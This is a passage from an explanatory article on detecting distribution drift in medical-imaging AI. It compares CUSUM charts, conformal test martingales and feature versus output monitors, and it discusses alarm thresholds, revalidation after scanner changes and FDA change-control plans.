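where μ₀ is the usual daily average and σ is its standard deviation. (From here on, σ refers to daily averages, not individual films.) If the daily averages follow a bell curve, this causes a false alarm about once a year. But the chart judges each day separately, so a steady shift of one σ takes 44 days to detect on average.

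A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart adds up small deviations over time. It uses one sum for upward shifts and another for downward shifts:

**S⁺_t = max(0, S⁺_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k)**

**S⁻_t = min(0, S⁻_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ + k)**

An alarm sounds when S⁺ rises above a limit h or S⁻ falls below −h. The allowance k moves the sums back towards zero when nothing has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) gives k = σ/2 and h = 4σ as common choices.

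With these settings, a steady upward shift of one σ adds σ/2 to the first sum each day. The sum reaches 4σ on the eighth day and exceeds it on the ninth. A shift of 0.3σ is smaller than the allowance, so the sum tends to fall back to zero, and only a run of high days can push it over the limit. A standard approximation gives these average times, assuming that days are independent:

| Chart | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a 1σ shift | Time to detect a 0.3σ shift |
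|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, 3σ limits | 370 days | 44 days | 253 days |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5σ, h = 4σ | 169 days | 8 days | 60 days |
| CUSUM, k = 0.15σ, h = 4σ | 24 days | 5 days | 17 days |
| CUSUM, k = 0.15σ, h = 8.7σ | 170 days | 11 days | 45 days |

Reducing the allowance makes the chart much more sensitive but produces a false alarm every few weeks. Raising the limit to compensate removes most of the benefit. A developer has to decide which size of shift matters most. A 0.3σ shift takes weeks to detect with any setting that keeps false alarms rare.

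The outbreak from the first section triples the daily misses, but with the bell curves used earlier, the extra 2% of unfamiliar films raise the overall average score by only 0.05 standard deviations. That is about one σ for the hospital network, so the CUSUM would take over a week to raise an alarm. A software update that raised every familiar score by 0.05 would look the same on the chart.

### The FDA researchers' experiments

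Zamzmi and colleagues, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two universities, tested both kinds of chart on public medical images. Their best results came from comparing each image's features with the average features of the training images. They flagged an image if its similarity to that average fell outside 3σ limits calculated from individual training images.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
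|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices across the body | CT slices in other directions | 98.0% | 11.6% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Other kinds of medical image | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 14.9% |

The 98.0% comes from the abstract, while the results tables give 98.5%. If the scores followed a bell curve, 3σ limits would flag about 0.3% of familiar images. The much higher rates in the first and last rows suggest that the limits didn't fit new images well, perhaps because the limits were based on the training data. The choice of features also mattered a great deal. The same method caught 1.4% of the unfamiliar CT slices when it used features from a network trained only to compress and reconstruct the slices.

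They then simulated two months of monitoring with 100 images a day. At most 1% of the images were unfamiliar in the first month. In the second month, the share rose to 3–5% for the CT slices and the children's X-rays, and to 2–4% for the other kinds of image. With the CT slices, the CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change, while the control chart took until day 34. With the other kinds of image, the CUSUM raised an alarm on the first day of the change, while the control chart could hardly detect it. The CUSUM also detected the children's X-rays quickly, but it had already raised false alarms in the first month.

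These changes were very coarse. A radiographer would notice an ultrasound scan among chest X-rays at a glance, and the network for the CT task had trained on labelled examples of the slices it was meant to detect. In a more realistic test, the method had to tell a Spanish hospital's chest X-rays apart from the American ones used for training. It caught 85.2% of the Spanish images with a false-alarm rate of 17.4%, but it was classifying individual images rather than monitoring a stream. Zamzmi and colleagues acknowledge that simulated streams may not capture real drift, and that their method doesn't identify its cause. Children's X-rays, a new site or a change in how staff took the images could all set off the same alarm.

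### Betting that the stream has changed

A conformal test martingale can update after every film and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a bet against the claim that new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set. If the claim is true, the conformal p-values of new films are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so no one can expect to profit from predicting them.

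The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each film, the wealth changes by the factor

**1 + ε × (p − 0.5)**

where p is the film's p-value and the bettor chooses ε before seeing it. Choosing −1 bets on low p-values, which unfamiliar films should have, 1 bets on high ones, and 0 is no bet. With ε = −1, p-values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 multiply the wealth by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a total of 2.18. A p-value of 0.9 then reduces it to 1.31.

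If nothing has changed, the average factor is exactly 1, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. A hospital that raises an alarm only when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs, whereas a CUSUM chart will eventually raise one.

Suppose a new scanner raises the familiar scores by half a standard deviation. A bettor with ε = −1 would gain about 10% per film and reach a wealth of 100 after roughly 50 films, or seven minutes at the hospital network. But before the drift, someone who always made this bet would typically lose about 4% per film and have almost nothing left after 1,000 films. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep redistributing the wealth among the three bets, which protects against such losses but slows the response somewhat.

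Exchangeability is a strict standard for a hospital, though. Winter films differ from summer films, so a sensitive enough martingale should raise an alarm every year. Prinster and colleagues try to avoid alarms about such mild changes by running two monitors. The secondary monitor checks only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main monitor starts weighting the calibration data to match the new inputs, much like the weighted p-values discussed earlier. An alarm from the main monitor then means either that the inputs have changed too much for the weighting to work, or that the correct answers for similar inputs have changed. If the secondary monitor has detected no change, the second explanation is more likely.

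In a test on medical-expenditure data, the inputs changed but the model's prediction ranges still contained the true answer at least as often as intended. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. In three datasets where the relationship between inputs and answers changed, the weighted martingale detected the change after an average of 116 to 190 inputs, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked the error rate directly.

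The main monitor needs the true answer for every input, so the hospital could run it only on films that radiologists have read, such as those from a random audit. The secondary monitor doesn't need true answers, but by itself it can't distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one.

### Whether an alarm means harm

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, distinguish three things an alarm could mean. A change is detectable if a statistical test can find it, task-relevant if it affects the model's outputs, and harmful if it worsens a particular measure of performance. They tested two public chest X-ray classifiers with one monitor that compared feature distributions and another that compared the logits for five diseases.

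The most informative experiment changed the features without changing the outputs. This is possible because the last layer of a classifier ignores many combinations of features. If a logit is 2a + b, for example, raising feature a by 1 and lowering b by 2 leaves it the same. In general, a change δ in the features h has no effect if the layer's weights W cancel it:

**Wδ = 0, so W(h + δ) = Wh**

These classifiers had 1,024 features, which could change in 1,013 independent directions without affecting any output. The table compares the alarms from such changes with the alarms from 30 kinds of image alteration, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness.

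| Change | Feature monitor | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed, outputs unchanged | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Altered images | 97% | 52% |
| Unaltered images | 3–7% | 3–7% |

The feature monitor correctly detected a change in the first row, but that change couldn't have affected any diagnosis. A feature monitor can also miss changes that an output monitor detects. In two other networks, Badea and colleagues added a constant to the logits by altering the features as little as possible. The four larger changes all set off the output monitor and made the predicted probabilities less accurate, but none set off the feature monitor.

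They also tested how well each monitor's readings predicted the size of the harm from unfamiliar kinds of alteration. One measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of disease and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). The change in the average predicted probability predicted this harm best, with about half the error of guessing the average harm, while the feature monitor did no better than that guess. For losses in AUROC, the order reversed, and the change in average probability did worse than guessing. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm it cares about before choosing a monitor.

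All the image alterations were artificial, and both main classifiers fell short of the average AUROC of 0.75 the researchers had required in advance. This makes the predictions of harm less certain, but the argument about changes that the last layer ignores doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy. Both additional networks exceeded 0.75 and gave the same result.

A change that doesn't alter the classifier's output can still affect handoffs. A Mahalanobis threshold uses the same features, so its false-alarm rate could double while every diagnosis stays the same. A softmax threshold would be unaffected. The hospital should therefore monitor the score that triggers the handoff, even if a different monitor better predicts the classifier's mistakes.

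### COVID-19 in a real stream

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. It compared samples of 500 images from different 30-day periods, using both image features and a classifier's outputs. This comparison detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the classifier's AUROC stayed roughly stable.

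This change may not have been harmless, even though AUROC stayed stable. AUROC covered 14 findings that the researchers extracted from radiology reports, and COVID-19 was not one of them. The model could have called every COVID-19 film "pneumonia" without its AUROC necessarily falling. When a new disease appears, stable performance on the known classes is weak evidence that the system is safe, and an alarm about the inputs may be the only early warning.

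Detecting drift depended heavily on sample size. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the proportion of men, a test with 4,000 images detected a 40% increase, but one with 500 images missed every increase up to 50%, the largest they tried. The hospital network receives 4,000 images in ten hours, while a small clinic might need months to collect that many.

The test's sensitivity also varied by age group. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers couldn't fully explain the difference, though patients over 65 already made up 62% of the total. If the hospital network's monitor behaved similarly, it could be slow to detect the takeover of the geriatric clinic. An administrator would know about the takeover months in advance and should tell the people who run the monitor.

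A newer approach is meant to raise an alarm only when the shift is harmful. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) work with models that classify table rows after being given a set of labelled examples. They briefly retrain part of the model to change its answers on a new batch while still classifying familiar, labelled examples correctly. These two goals conflict when the batch is familiar. If the model can change its answers on the new batch without getting worse on the familiar examples, the batch probably differs in a way that affects the model.

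Across 14 datasets, this method matched or beat 15 alternatives at detecting harmful shifts, and it struck the best balance on harmless ones. But its main theorem covers only severe shifts, and the theorem's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. They also chose a setting for the main comparison using examples of known shifts, which a hospital might not have.

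### The alarm's own threshold

Monitoring for drift also requires a threshold, because someone has to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2022) aims to establish how often that alarm will be false.

After each new input, many monitors compare a window of the most recent inputs with a reference set. If the window contains 1,000 films, successive windows share 999 of them, so when the first raises no alarm, the second probably won't either. A threshold with a 1% chance of a false alarm on the first test therefore has a lower, unknown chance on later ones. This makes the monitor less sensitive than intended, and it takes longer to detect real drift. Cobb and colleagues use simulations on familiar data to set a separate threshold for each of the first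 tests, after which the threshold stays constant. This keeps the chance of a false alarm about the same at every step.

If the hospital chose an average of 200 days between false alarms, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.5% a day. The chance of at least one in a year would still be 84%, so the hospital needs to plan for investigations that find nothing.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* that no single alarm threshold guarantees the best accuracy for every dataset, model and method of adaptation. They also prove that detecting every change immediately, without false alarms, may not give the best accuracy. A tiny change might trigger retraining that makes the model forget something useful.

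Their third theorem is that the best sequence of changing thresholds is at least as good as the best fixed one. This follows directly from counting a fixed threshold as a sequence that never changes, and it doesn't provide a way to find the best sequence. Their algorithm tries to find a good one by running three versions of the model after each alarm, as if the alarm had been late, on time or false. It then adjusts the threshold according to which version does best. On airline data, this reduced one detector's alarms from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. With another detector and training schedule on the same data, accuracy fell from 55.6% to 52.2%.

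In these experiments the true answers arrived continuously, and an alarm led to automatic retraining. At the hospital, an alarm leads people to investigate, which is slower and more expensive, so the right threshold also depends on the cost of investigating.

### What happens after an alarm

Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology*, base their advice on Geneva University Hospitals, which scan more than 230,000 tissue slides a year. They point out that a fixed, deterministic algorithm shouldn't drift by itself. If its results change, something in the staining, scanning or data handling has probably changed, and the laboratory should try to correct that first. Adjusting the algorithm may create a new version, which would need to be validated again.

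When the laboratory knows about a change, it should run checks without waiting for an alarm. In Geneva's practice, new stains, scanners and scanner software trigger checks, and the amount of testing depends on the size of the change. A new scanner model counts as a major change and requires comprehensive revalidation. When the laboratory replaces a scanner with another of the same model, it can do a smaller check, comparing the colours of a reference slide and confirming that the algorithm's outputs stay within set limits.

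For one tool that detects stomach bacteria, staff also check four slides per scanner model every quarter. This would reveal a complete failure, but if a scanner caused errors on 10% of slides, the four slides would include an error only 34% of the time. Software therefore also tracks image quality and the distribution of the tool's scores.

The best check is to run the same slides through both the old and new systems. Because the tissue is identical, any difference in the OOD score must come from the equipment or processing, so drift can't be mistaken for an influx of unfamiliar cases. Radiologists can't routinely X-ray patients twice, but after a software update they could process the same raw images with both versions.

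Revalidating a handoff threshold is harder than revalidating the model's diagnoses. If radiologists read 1,000 random films from a new scanner, they can estimate a 5% false-alarm rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. But only about ten of those films would be unfamiliar, far too few to distinguish a 20% miss rate from a 40% one. The hospital would need to deliberately collect unfamiliar films from the new scanner, starting with easy ones such as knees and failed exposures.

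If the old threshold no longer works, changing it may require regulatory approval. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission. In its guidance on these plans for AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Article 43 of the EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use.

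Such a plan could specify how many films the manufacturer will collect after a scanner change, how it will choose the new threshold and which tests the threshold must pass. The regulator would then review the recalibration method in advance. This seems a sensible compromise between a permanent threshold and one that software changes every night, but it depends on the manufacturer, because a hospital can't create a plan for someone else's device.

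Methods for checking AI devices after deployment are still under development. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the nonprofit ECRI, said on November 18 that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable. He also urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a tool. Someone has to be able to override the system immediately, suspend it across a department and decide when it is safe to restart. Without those decisions, a hospital could detect drift within minutes but keep using the old threshold for weeks.
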